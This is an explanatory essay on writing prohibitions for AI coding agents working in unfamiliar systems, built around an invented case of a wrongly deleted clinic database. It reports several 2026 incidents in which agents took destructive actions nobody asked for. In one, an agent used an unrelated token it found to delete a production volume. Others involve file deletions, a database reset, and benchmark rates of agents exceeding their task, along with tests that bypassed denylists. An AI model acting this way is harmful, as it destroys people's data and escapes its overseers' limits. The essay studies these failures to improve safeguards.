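# Specifying What an AI Agent Must Never Do in an Unfamiliar Software Environment

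## Rules for an agent in software it has not seen before

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and call online services to finish a task described in words. Companies give these agents work that programmers used to do by hand, from fixing bugs to clearing out old data. A person who takes on this work must also learn what not to do to the company's system, and learns most of these prohibitions by asking colleagues or noticing what they avoid. An agent new to the system can learn them only from what it can read there and what somebody has written down for it. Writing prohibitions for such an agent is a separate problem from making the agent obey them, and has received much less attention.

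In an invented case, a small company sells scheduling software to clinics. Storage costs have gone up, so an engineer asks an agent that has never worked on the company's code to delete the old test databases. The agent lists the databases on the server, searches the code for mentions of them, and picks out the twenty-six whose names begin with `test_` and whose structure nobody has changed for a year. It deletes them all. One of them, `test_northgate`, began as a trial for a clinic called Northgate. The clinic liked the product, signed a contract and kept using the same database, because moving the data would have meant a weekend without appointments. Everyone on the support team knows to leave that database alone, but nobody has written that down.

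The engineer had the authority to make the request, the agent had valid credentials, and every command worked as documented. A new employee might have made the same mistake, but would probably have asked someone first. Similar incidents have happened in practice.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens between the request and the deletion, using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as the example. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists a directory. The harness carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and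 a single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Course slides from UT Austin trace one step of this kind through its layers. The model proposes running a project's tests. The harness checks the command against its policy and passes it to the operating system, which runs it. The result, two tests failed and fourteen passed, goes back into the text the model uses to choose its next step. Most enforcement happens between the model's proposal and its execution, when a program can compare the action with a rule.

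The loop also limits what an agent can know. In the invented case, the agent had only a name and a date for `test_northgate` from a listing, and a search of the code found nothing. An agent can also lose information it has read. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness replaces a conversation that grows too long with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear when this happens.

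The agent can change far more than it understands. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the same terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. Northgate's appointments can be recovered only if somebody made a backup.

### Code, history and live systems

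Most of what an agent reads comes from a repository, which stores a project's files and a record of how they have changed. According to *About Version Control*, a chapter in the handbook for the version-control system Git, a developer can use such a record to restore an earlier version, compare changes over time, and see who last modified something that might be causing trouble. The record is made up of commits, and Git's glossary defines a commit as a single point in the project's history. Each commit records its author, its date and a link to the commit or commits before it. Every copy of a repository ordinarily includes the full history, so an agent that can read the code can usually also read years of decisions about it.

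That history covers only files, so it does not show who logs in to a database or what the sales department promised a clinic unless someone put the fact into a file or a commit message. The agent in the invented case made a sensible search of the repository and correctly found no mention of `test_northgate`, because the setting that connected the clinic to its database was on a server.

Companies usually run several copies of their software. Developers make changes in a development environment, often on their own machines. Teams rehearse releases in a staging system, which imitates the live one as closely as possible. The live system is called production, and a mistake there reaches customers immediately. The boundaries vary between companies, and a version still under test may connect to the production database. "Test" and "production" therefore describe how people use a system, and that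 use can change while the name stays the same. `test_northgate` became a production database on the day the clinic signed. A rule against deleting production databases would have been correct, but it would not have protected this one unless someone had also specified which databases count as production.

### Where a rule can live

The engineer could have put the rule in the request by asking the agent to delete the old test databases but leave `test_northgate` alone. A rule in the request fits the task, and by the conventions of AGENTS.md, an open format for instruction files, what the user types in the conversation overrides anything in a file. But the rule lasts only as long as the conversation, and the engineer has to know about Northgate and remember the clinic while typing.

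An instruction file, which is a text file that sits with the code and that the harness adds to the prompt, lasts longer. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the AGENTS.md format. It is ordinary text with no required fields, and its website suggests including whatever one would tell a new teammate. A large project can keep several such files in different directories, and where they conflict, the agent follows the one closest to the file it is editing. The same file can serve several products. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), GitHub's agent reads AGENTS.md and the equivalent files for Claude and Gemini.

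Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, argues that these files are useful for recording what an agent cannot reliably infer from the repository. For example, the obvious build command may produce an incomplete program, or a directory may hold generated code that nobody should edit by hand. Northgate's database is another example. Studies disagree about how much instruction files help, and a file works only by influencing the model. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the contents as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. Kearns also advises against using instruction files in place of access controls.

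The remaining place for a rule is the product's permission settings, which the harness applies whatever the model decides. Slides from UT Austin divide the settings of Codex and Claude Code into those that control what the agent can touch and those that control when it must ask. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users can write rules that allow an action, deny it, or make the agent ask first. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

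This order matters for the database job. If the company had denied every use of `dropdb`, a standard command for deleting a database, the agent could not have used it to delete Northgate's data. But the rule would also have blocked the agent from using `dropdb` on the twenty-five databases the engineer did want gone, and no allow rule could have made an exception for them. A rule against only the exact command `dropdb test_northgate` would have let the rest of the work proceed, but the agent could still have deleted Northgate's database by adding an option to the command or using a different program. Anthropic says that a deny rule on a command covers the form the agent usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

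Rules in any of these places can be written as a list. A denylist names the forbidden items and allows everything else. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a documented list of specific elements that a policy decision blocks. For the database job, it might contain `test_northgate`, and it would protect only the databases its author had thought of. An allowlist names the permitted items and blocks everything else, which NIST's glossary describes as denying by default and allowing by exception. For the same job, someone would have to check each name before adding it, but a forgotten database would be safe.

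### Specification and enforcement

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) asks the same three questions about a secure system as about any other computer system: what it is supposed to do, how it does it, and whether it really works. Security engineers call these policy, mechanism and assurance. Specification belongs to policy. It includes deciding that no agent may delete Northgate's database and wording that rule to cover the right database and every way of destroying it. This is separate from enforcement, which means blocking the command when an agent issues it.

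The rule and the guard can fail separately. If the rule is good but the guard is weak, the agent finds a way round the guard. Better enforcement doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong. Suppose the company's guard recognises every possible way of deleting a database, but the rule only forbids deleting databases whose names begin with `prod_`. None of the twenty-six deletions involves such a name, so the guard correctly allows them all and the clinic loses its appointments.

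Lampson's example of a policy is "Company confidential information should be accessible only to properly authorized employees". Before a computer can apply it, someone has to say precisely which information is confidential and which employees are authorised. Lampson grants that one can regard those descriptions either as more detailed policy or as the beginning of the implementation, so the border between specification and enforcement is slightly unclear. Either way, the details have to come from people who know the company, because a guard cannot supply them.

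Lampson also points out that people notice too little access sooner than too much. Those who cannot do their work complain at once, while excess access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. The same should hold for agents. If a prohibition blocks routine work, somebody will probably loosen it the same day, but nobody will notice a missing prohibition until an agent runs into a case the rule would have covered. A company that corrects its rules only in response to complaints will therefore tend to make them more permissive.

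Research on the security of coding agents has concentrated on enforcement. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveyed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted them into 17 categories. Some of the enforcement mechanisms check actions against rules in a formal logic, some issue permissions that expire when a subtask ends, and others track where information flows between agents and tools. All the papers assume that a trustworthy author wrote the policy correctly, and they address only whether the system enforces it. Rashidi calls this the assumption of an "honest policy author", a slightly misleading name because the concern is error rather than bad faith. No paper in the survey examined what happens when a policy contradicts itself, is too permissive by mistake, or grants broad access because its author was in a hurry and narrow access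 takes more work to define.

Rashidi acknowledges that the search behind this negative finding was not exhaustive and may have missed relevant work. The finding also covers only research on enforcement, so it does not mean that nobody has studied how people write rules. Within those limits, the finding is striking because the mechanisms otherwise have so little in common.

Rashidi also suggests that errors in writing policies are plausibly at least as large a source of real risk as failures to enforce them. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from ShellSieve, an automated test in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 denylists that researchers had collected from GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile. The test shows how easily another command can achieve a forbidden result, but not how often developers forgot to forbid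 something, which is what happened to Northgate. A developer who forbids a command while meaning to forbid its effect has arguably already made a specification error. Still, nobody in the survey measured errors in writing policies directly, and Rashidi calls for a study that would.

The same survey also describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which researchers counted how often agents took harmless-looking steps that nobody had requested. When they removed the statement of what the agent was authorized to do from the prompt, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. As Rashidi observes, the agents already had technical permission to take those steps, so a permission check would not necessarily have stopped them.

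The invented case raises three questions about rules like the one the company lacked. The first is whether people can state such rules before an agent arrives, when the dangerous facts are the ones everybody takes for granted. The second is whether the agent can infer what is forbidden from the code, its history and the way the organisation works. The third is whether a written rule, such as a handbook sentence about leaving customers' data alone, can be translated into something a program can check against a command without losing its intended meaning.

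## What a complete prohibition has to say

All three questions assume that people can recognise a complete rule. Suppose the scheduling company, after losing Northgate's appointments, adds what looks like a complete rule to its instruction file: "Never delete a database that customers use." An agent could follow this rule carefully and still delete `test_northgate` again, because nothing the agent can read connects that database to a customer.

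### The parts of a prohibition

A complete prohibition specifies six things: who it binds, what action it forbids, what target it protects, when it applies, what exceptions it allows, and who may approve a departure from it. An author may leave a part out on purpose, such as the condition when a ban always applies, but leaving one out by accident causes problems.

In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms* of *Norm and Action*, published from lectures he gave at St Andrews in 1959 and 1960, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright divides a prescription into its character (whether something ought to, may or must not be done), its content, its condition of application, the authority who issues it, the subject who receives it, and the occasion it is for. He calls the first three the norm-kernel, which prescriptions share with other types of norm. The last three belong only to prescriptions,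 because somebody gives a prescription to somebody else. Von Wright also considers promulgation, making the prescription known to its subjects, essential to every prescription. By that standard, the support team's understanding about Northgate was never a prescription for the agent and was closer to a custom.

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for NIST, describes security software that decides which requests a system should carry out by comparing each one with a policy. The policy refers to attributes of the subject making the request, attributes of the object it concerns, the operation, and "environment conditions" such as the time of day or the current threat level. (This "environment" is narrower than everything an agent can reach.) In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department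 may view the records of heart patients. Whoever writes that rule does not need to know any nurse by name, and the rule covers a newly hired nurse as soon as somebody records the right job and department. The subject can also be a program, though Hu and colleagues hold that every operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority to perform it.

In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a norm as *n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*), where *r* is the governed behaviour, *s* the scope, *c* the activation condition and *e* the exception, if there is one. They use this scheme in RepoNorm, a system that extracts norms from repositories. From the sentence "For new tests, use pytest" (pytest is a testing tool), they get the behaviour "use pytest", a scope of every file under `tests/`, the condition "when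 adding new tests", and no exception.

| Part | Access-control scheme | Repository-norm scheme | The customer-database rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Subject and its attributes | No field | Unstated |
| Action | Operation | Governed behaviour | "Delete" |
| Target | Object and its attributes | Scope, as file paths | "A database that customers use" |
| Condition | Environment conditions | Activation condition | "Never", so in all circumstances |
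| Exception | No separate field; priorities between rules | Exception | None |
| Approver | The object's owner sets the policy | No field | Unstated |

The gaps follow from each scheme's purpose. An access-control system answers requests one at a time, so it needs the requester's identity. A repository norm applies to whoever changes the files, and its four fields are roughly von Wright's kernel with an exception added. Neither scheme would easily express the Northgate rule. The repository norm relies on a file path, which cannot identify a database on a server. The access-control scheme can describe the database, but only if someone has recorded that a customer uses it.

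In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a benchmark of vague instructions to coding agents, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow NIST's attributes and hold the subject fixed. They call action, object and environment the minimum an agent needs to act safely, and treat the difference between a development system and a shared production system as part of the environment. This fits awkwardly with Hu and colleagues' definition of environment conditions as independent of the object, since being in production is a fact about the database. The classification matters because if being in production is an attribute of the database, somebody has to record it there and change it when a trial clinic signs a contract, and nobody at the scheduling company had that job.

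### Filling in the customer-database rule

The sentence is an imperative without a subject, so it doesn't specify who must obey it. In an agent's instruction file, it presumably addresses the agent. But suppose the agent writes a clean-up script and an engineer runs it later. The agent has deleted nothing, and the engineer may never have read the instruction file. A safer wording would bind everyone who works on the company's systems, along with any program they write or start.

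**Action.** A database keeps its contents in tables, and dropping a table removes it and everything in it. If the agent drops Northgate's appointments table, the clinic cannot open on Monday, but the database still exists. A ban on deleting databases, read literally, does not cover this, although no one at the company would accept that excuse. Emptying the table raises the same difficulty, as does changing the password that the clinic's software uses to connect. Von Wright observes that "Smoking prohibited" both forbids lighting a cigarette and orders a smoker to put one out. Similarly, a ban on deleting should presumably require the agent to stop any deletion already under way when it reads the rule.

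**Target.** The prohibition needs to define both "customers" and "use". A salesperson's demo account full of invented patients belongs to no customer. It is less clear whether a demo account belongs to a customer when a prospective clinic has spent two weeks entering its real staff and opening hours, as Northgate once did. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, draws on the study of norms to distinguish regulative norms, which oblige, permit or forbid, from constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. "A clinic on a trial counts as a customer" is constitutive, and the ban on deletion depends on it. In many companies, the sales department would decide who is a customer while an engineer writes the ban, and the two may never consult each other.

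"Use" is no easier to define. A clinic that closed in the spring may not have logged in since, but may still need its records for years. Products fill such gaps with guesses. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Until a company names its own sensitive systems, Anthropic's default is a broad heuristic, such as treating any host or namespace with `prod` or `production` in its name as sensitive. That rule could miss Northgate's database, which had `test` in its name.

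**Condition and exception.** "Never" makes the rule what von Wright calls categorical, meaning that it applies whenever there is an opportunity to do what it forbids. An order to shut the window if it starts raining is hypothetical, because it carries a further condition. The company cannot have meant its rule to be categorical, because clinics leave and ask for their data to be erased, and engineers who move a database to a new server eventually delete the old copy.

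In logic, an exception can be rewritten as a condition. The *Pinocchio* thesis treats an exception as a permission that defeats a prohibition, so that "*p* is forbidden, but permitted given *q*" becomes "if not *q*, then *p* is forbidden". Whether the prohibition applies depends on whether the system can infer *q* from what it knows, so the wording matters a lot for an agent with incomplete knowledge. If the rule forbids deletion *when customers use the database*, an agent that finds no sign of customers may go ahead. If the rule forbids deletion *unless someone has confirmed that no customer uses the database*, the same agent has to stop. The agent in the invented case searched the code and found nothing, so it would have lost the appointments under the first wording and kept them under the second. But the second wording would also have stopped it from deleting the other twenty-five databases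 until somebody had confirmed each one.

**Approver.** The approver could be the engineer who made the request, the head of support, who knows about Northgate, or the clinic itself. Hu and colleagues give authority over an object to its owner, but that leaves the approver unclear here, because the company owns the server and the clinic may well own the appointments. The contract might settle the question, but the agent is unlikely to have read it.

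With these gaps filled, the rule might read:

> Nobody working on the company's systems, and no agent or program acting for them, may destroy a clinic's records or cut the clinic off from them. This includes clinics on a trial, from the day they enter real data. Every database counts as holding such records unless the support team has confirmed that it does not. Erasure that a clinic has requested in writing is an exception. The head of support may approve any other exception in writing, naming the database.

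This version is about ten times as long as the original, and few engineers would write it unprompted. It is still incomplete, because people could disagree about what counts as "real data". But most of the remaining disputes would be about facts, and the text identifies someone who can settle them.

### Duties, preferences, task limits and missing permissions

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually starts from "it is obligatory that", written O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), *p* is then forbidden when O(not-*p*) holds, permissible when O(not-*p*) does not hold, and optional when neither *p* nor not-*p* is obligatory. A prohibition is therefore an obligation to refrain. Von Wright reaches the same result, but his notation separates a rule against destroying a thing from a duty to preserve it, which includes stopping it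 from vanishing by itself. Ordinary language blurs the two. If an agent notices that a scheduled job will remove Northgate's database at midnight, a bare prohibition on deletion lets it leave the job alone. A duty to preserve the database would require it to act, or at least to warn someone. A company that wants such help has to ask for it separately, and should first consider how far it wants an agent to intervene in other people's scheduled jobs.

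A preference is weaker than a prohibition. "Archive old databases rather than deleting them, where practical" lets the agent decide whether archiving is worth the effort. Von Wright does not count advice and recommendations as norms. He et al. do, but they label each norm as required, recommended or merely observed in the code. Without such labels, an agent may confuse requirements with common practices in the code.

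Other limits come from the task. The engineer asked the agent to delete the old test databases. If the agent had also deleted old log files because the aim was to save storage, it would have gone too far, even though no rule protected the logs. Ji and colleagues distinguish between acting on the wrong object and doing more than the task requires, for instance by using an overly broad command on the right object. Anthropic's internal incident log includes agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction and attempting to restructure a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to the model taking initiative that the user had not intended. Limits of this kind end with the task, so the engineer can ask the agent to delete the logs tomorrow without changing any rule.

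Finally, an action may lack a permission. Von Wright calls an act weakly permitted if nobody has forbidden it, and strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and allowed it. He insists on the difference because nobody can list every possible act in advance. People could not get drunk, he remarks, before somebody had discovered how to distil alcohol. No specific rule covers a new act at first, and there are two obvious general rules that could. The rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted works without contradiction, and a denylist applies it. The reverse rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, leads to absurdity if taken strictly, because if no one has permitted either deleting a file or leaving it alone, both are forbidden. Von Wright fixes this by applying the rule only to doing things, so that refraining is always allowed, and a sensible allowlist does the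 same.

An allowlist may block an action because someone objects to it or only because nobody thought about it. The agent should stop in both cases, but an engineer who then allows the action is overruling somebody only if it was deliberately prohibited. If the permission was simply forgotten, the engineer is completing the policy by adding it.

### When a prohibition meets a duty

When the Northgate clinic leaves, its contract obliges the company to erase its data within thirty days, but the company's own rule forbids deleting the database. Standard deontic logic rules out such a conflict, because one of its axioms is that if *p* is obligatory, not-*p* is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if two contradictory duties are added anyway, everything becomes obligatory. That would include deleting every other clinic's data. One response is to distinguish duties that hold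 other things being equal from the duty that holds all things considered. For example, a parent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but whose child is choking, has a duty to keep the promise and a duty to take the child to hospital, and the second overrides the first.

When duties conflict, someone has to decide which overrides the other, and systems do this by different conventions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) proves that under one convention, a narrower duty or permission stated after a broad prohibition adds an exception to it, but a broad prohibition stated after a narrower duty defeats the duty. For example, if the company bans deleting customer databases in January and promises in March to erase the data of clinics that leave, the promise is an exception to the ban. If the promise came first, the ban would cancel it. Claude Code's permission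 rules put denials first, whatever order the rules are written in, while under the AGENTS.md convention the file nearest the code takes precedence. So the same two sentences could have different results depending on where and when someone wrote them. NIST's guide puts this information in a "metapolicy", which records details such as a rule's author, its effective date and how to resolve conflicts. A small company can more simply write the exception into the prohibition, as the longer version above does.

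### Banning an effect or banning a command

The customer-database rule is meant to prevent an effect the company fears, which is a clinic losing its records by any means. A database can be lost because someone runs a database command, deletes its files, or closes the hosting account. A list of commands cannot define this effect because it would have to cover every tool on the system, including tools installed later. Most of the published denylists that Rashidi discusses proved fragile for this reason. A list can also block too much, as a ban on every use of `dropdb` would have done.

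Deontic logic can express a ban on an effect. In an analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Meyer in 1988, an action α is forbidden if carrying it out necessarily leads to a violation, written [α]V. The ban covers any command with that result, whatever its name, but not actions that only sometimes cause a violation. Restarting a database server during a busy hour, for example, usually does no harm but occasionally corrupts data, so it would not be forbidden. It would not be strongly permissible either, because a matching definition reserves that term for actions guaranteed to end acceptably. Most of the operations that worry engineers meet neither definition. A ban on an effect therefore has to specify how much risk is too much, or else name the risky operations and require approval for them.

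One reason to keep some bans on specific commands is that a program can compare a command with a pattern before anything runs, whereas predicting the command's effect takes knowledge of the system that the program may lack. It makes sense to write the prohibition in terms of the effect and to treat the list of commands as a partial way of enforcing it. If the author writes down only the list, no one can check it against what the author wanted.

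### Hard cases

Suppose the company holds three copies of Northgate's database. Three agents working on separate tasks each delete one, after checking that other copies exist. The commands are identical, but only the last deletion does any damage. A ban on an effect handles this correctly as long as each agent checks the system immediately before acting, because whether a deletion is forbidden depends on what remains at that moment. It is harder to say whom the ban binds. Von Wright discusses a captain who tells the passengers that someone ought to leave the boat. No particular passenger has a duty to go, and von Wright suggests that the order is addressed to the passengers as a group. Similarly, "at least one copy must survive" binds the agents as a group and does not settle which of them should hold back, so somebody has to designate the copy that stays.

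A sequence of actions can also do harm before it finishes. An agent moving Northgate to a new server might export the data, delete the old database and load the export into the new one. If everything works, the clinic ends up with all its records, so the agent hasn't broken a rule that covers only the final result. But between the deletion and the end of the load, the appointments exist only in a single untested file. Logicians call a rule about the end state a "goal norm" and a rule that also covers the states along the way a "process norm". The customer-database rule needs to be a process norm that requires the records to be recoverable at every moment.

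Now suppose Northgate has left, and the company has returned its data and erased the live database. One line in the instruction file still forbids changes to an `appointments_export` folder that only Northgate ever used. The reason for the ban is gone, but the ban remains in force because its author didn't limit it to "while Northgate is a customer". The agent should leave the folder alone and mention that the rule looks out of date. If it decided for itself that the ban was no longer needed, it would be making an inference very close to the one that went wrong earlier, when an agent concluded from an old name and an unchanged structure that nobody needed `test_northgate`. Recording the reason for a ban and a date for reviewing it would help the approver decide whether to keep the rule. Neither is among the six parts, because neither affects what is forbidden today.

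The remaining case is a ban that the user may waive but the agent may not. In Claude Code's auto mode, `soft_deny` rules work this way. They block an action unless the user's message directly and specifically describes it, whereas `hard_deny` rules block an action whatever the user wants. In Anthropic's example, a request to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which can overwrite a shared branch's history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The agent cannot waive the rule itself, and a rule it could set aside on its own judgment would be only advice. This restriction agrees with von Wright's view that people can give themselves permission only in a secondary sense.

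By this test, "delete the old test databases" was too general to authorise the deletion of `test_northgate`. If the engineer had copied the list of twenty-six names into the request, the authorisation would have been specific but just as mistaken, because the engineer did not know about the clinic either. The product also does not ensure that the person waiving a rule is entitled to waive it. Anthropic warns that an exception added by an individual developer can override an organisation's `soft_deny` rule, and directs companies that need a firm boundary to centrally managed deny rules. The waiver for Northgate's database would have to come from the support team, the only people who knew what was in it.

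## Why local prohibitions are hard to state in advance

Anyone on the support team could have written the rule that would have saved Northgate's database, and it would have taken a minute. A missing rule usually looks this easy to write once an agent has done the damage. Before then, the company would have had to pick out that one fact from everything its staff know about its systems, along with every other fact that might matter some day. The argument that no company can do this in advance has five premises:

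1. Whether an action does harm depends on facts about the particular system.
2. Much of the knowledge of those facts is tacit, or several people each hold a piece of it.
3. Nobody can list all the actions that could cause the harm.
4. The author writes the rule before the relevant facts are visible.
5. A rule broad enough to be safe anyway also forbids useful work.

If all five hold, no set of prohibitions written in advance can be both complete and narrow enough to let the agent work. Three incidents from 2026 show that some of the five hold better than others.

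### Three deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. In April its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database the day before. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging system when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. It found a token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway one deletion request. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's explanation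 of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused it, but the agent had clearly not established the local fact that the volume held production data.

In the September incident, a developer had asked an agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent, Claude Code, found that the existing script could not update the project's test copy in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent did not know that some of the copy's folders led outside it, and its script followed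 them into the working project and deleted the files it found there. According to its log, the script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the working project.

In July, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", and the agent supplied the address of the live one instead. Madden (2026), who leads the team behind Prisma's open-source tool, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. The command reset all 22 tables to whatever an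 outdated folder of instructions described. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, adds that two tables vanished because the folder did not mention them, though the developer could recover most of the content. The missing local fact was that the address belonged to the live site.

The July and September accounts come from the owners' Reddit posts. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the number of files lost in September, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original post has since been deleted. The PocketOS case is better documented because the host published its own account. None of the three cases can show how often agents make harmful deletions, because people rarely post about deletions that go well.

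### The same command, harmless elsewhere

All three cases support the premise that harm depends on local facts. The Railway request would have been ordinary cleanup if staging alone had used the volume. The September script would have worked on a copy without junctions, and the Prisma command is routine when the address points to a database nobody needs.

Some actions, however, are recognizably wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the particular company. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. Most often, the model tried to redefine the variable holding the location of the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A general rule written in advance could forbid this, but the model would presumably still have broken it, because it was not trying to delete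 the home folder.

Experiments suggest that agents most often go wrong when they are uncertain about the target. Ji and colleagues built 69 operations tasks and varied only the wording of the instruction, which gave 2,208 prompts. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it touched something it should not have or did more than the task required. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of actions on the wrong object. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions vague, and the agents could not ask for approval of each action, so error rates may be lower in ordinary work. But every version of a task used the same environment and differed only in how much the agent had to find out for itself.

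### What people know and do not say

The word "tacit" covers several kinds of unstated knowledge. The support team could easily have put its knowledge of Northgate into words, but nobody did, because everyone who needed it already had it. Other knowledge is harder to state. An experienced engineer may feel uneasy about a server without being able to say why, which makes it hard to turn that unease into a policy.

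At PocketOS, Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes, though Railway did. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the whole account, and that narrower kinds existed but the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation at all. Whichever description is fairer, Crane could not have written "never use the domain token to delete a volume" without knowing that the token could do so.

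The other two incidents support the premise much less. A program can list the junctions in a Windows folder in seconds, and Prisma's documentation warns users not to give the live database and the shadow database the same address. Because these facts were available, an agent that inspected its environment before deleting anything might not have needed a rule about them. The premise applies best to facts held in people's memories or in another company's records, as Northgate's contract was.

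### Actions that no list contains

PocketOS had given its agent rules. The agent quoted one of them afterwards: "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", unless the user explicitly asks. The agent had used `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending requests over the internet, rather than git. Whoever wrote a rule about version control had no reason to think of storage volumes. In September the dangerous program did not exist until the agent wrote it, and the July command has a name that suggests comparison.

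In *Circumscription* (1980), John McCarthy called the general difficulty the qualification problem. A rule for when a person can cross a river in a rowing boat must require that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken, and that they fit each other. One can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy was writing about when an action succeeds, but prohibitions raise the same problem about when an action is safe. Deleting a test copy is safe if it has no junctions, no running program is reading from it, it does not hold the only version of last week's results, and so on.

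McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a formal way of jumping to a conclusion. It lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those it can infer from what it knows. If it knows of nothing wrong with the boat, it assumes the boat is usable. People reason like this all day, and an agent that did not could hardly start work. But this reasoning also led the agent to lose Northgate's appointments, because nothing it had read connected the database to a customer and it proceeded as though no customer existed. The assumption is reasonable when a mistake would only waste a trip to the river, but it is reckless when the mistake would be permanent.

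A rule can forbid an effect instead of listing actions, as the longer version of the customer-database rule does, but whoever applies it needs local facts to recognise the actions it covers. Alternatively, a tool maker can remove dangerous actions from the tools without knowing anything about the user's company. Madden says that Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, so there is no longer a field where an agent could enter the wrong address. Madden is promoting a product, and concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from opening its own connection and running any command.

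### Rules written before the facts

Lawyers faced this problem before programmers did. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a motor car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle the question. Hart says that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they have a core of plain cases surrounded by borderline cases that their wording does not resolve.

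Hart traces this difficulty to two handicaps of anyone who makes rules. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", because legislators cannot know every combination of circumstances that will arise. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim". Until somebody brings a toy car to the park, the legislators have not decided whether they care more about quiet there or about children's enjoyment of it.

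Both handicaps applied at the scheduling company. During Northgate's trial period, nobody knew that its test database would become a live one, and nobody had decided whether the company owed protection to data that a clinic had entered before signing a contract. Better records would have helped with the missing knowledge, but the question of protection required a decision, and companies tend to put off such decisions until a case forces them to decide. Hart did not think rule-makers should try to settle everything beforehand, since that means deciding cases blindly. A court can decide the toy car case when it arises, but an agent's deletion takes nine seconds, and nobody reviews the command before it runs unless somebody has added an approval step.

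Economists reach a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, and real contracts fall far short of that. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare such contracts with the objectives that designers give to AI systems. Parties leave gaps because they fail to foresee a situation, because writing a clause for it would cost more than it is worth, or because no outsider could verify that it had occurred. A gap may therefore be sensible. If a company has ten thousand folders and databases, and most could be repaired within an hour after an accident, writing a rule for each would be foolish. But nobody can tell which few need a rule without first going through them all.

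A rule can refer to facts that become known only after it is written, which weakens the premise about timing. For example, "Do not delete any database listed in the customer register" can stay the same for years while the register changes. The company then doesn't have to predict which trial clinics will sign, only keep the register up to date. That is much easier, though people forget to do it.

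### The price of a broad rule

A company could write very broad rules to cover the cases that narrow ones miss, but broad rules can also block work the agent was asked to do. A rule against deleting any database would have protected Northgate, and it would also have stopped the engineer's task at the first step. In an account of the July incident, Antipov recommends read-only access by default, separate test databases, and human confirmation before any command that changes a database's structure. With read-only access alone, the agent could not have repaired the live database's structure, which was part of what the developer wanted it to do.

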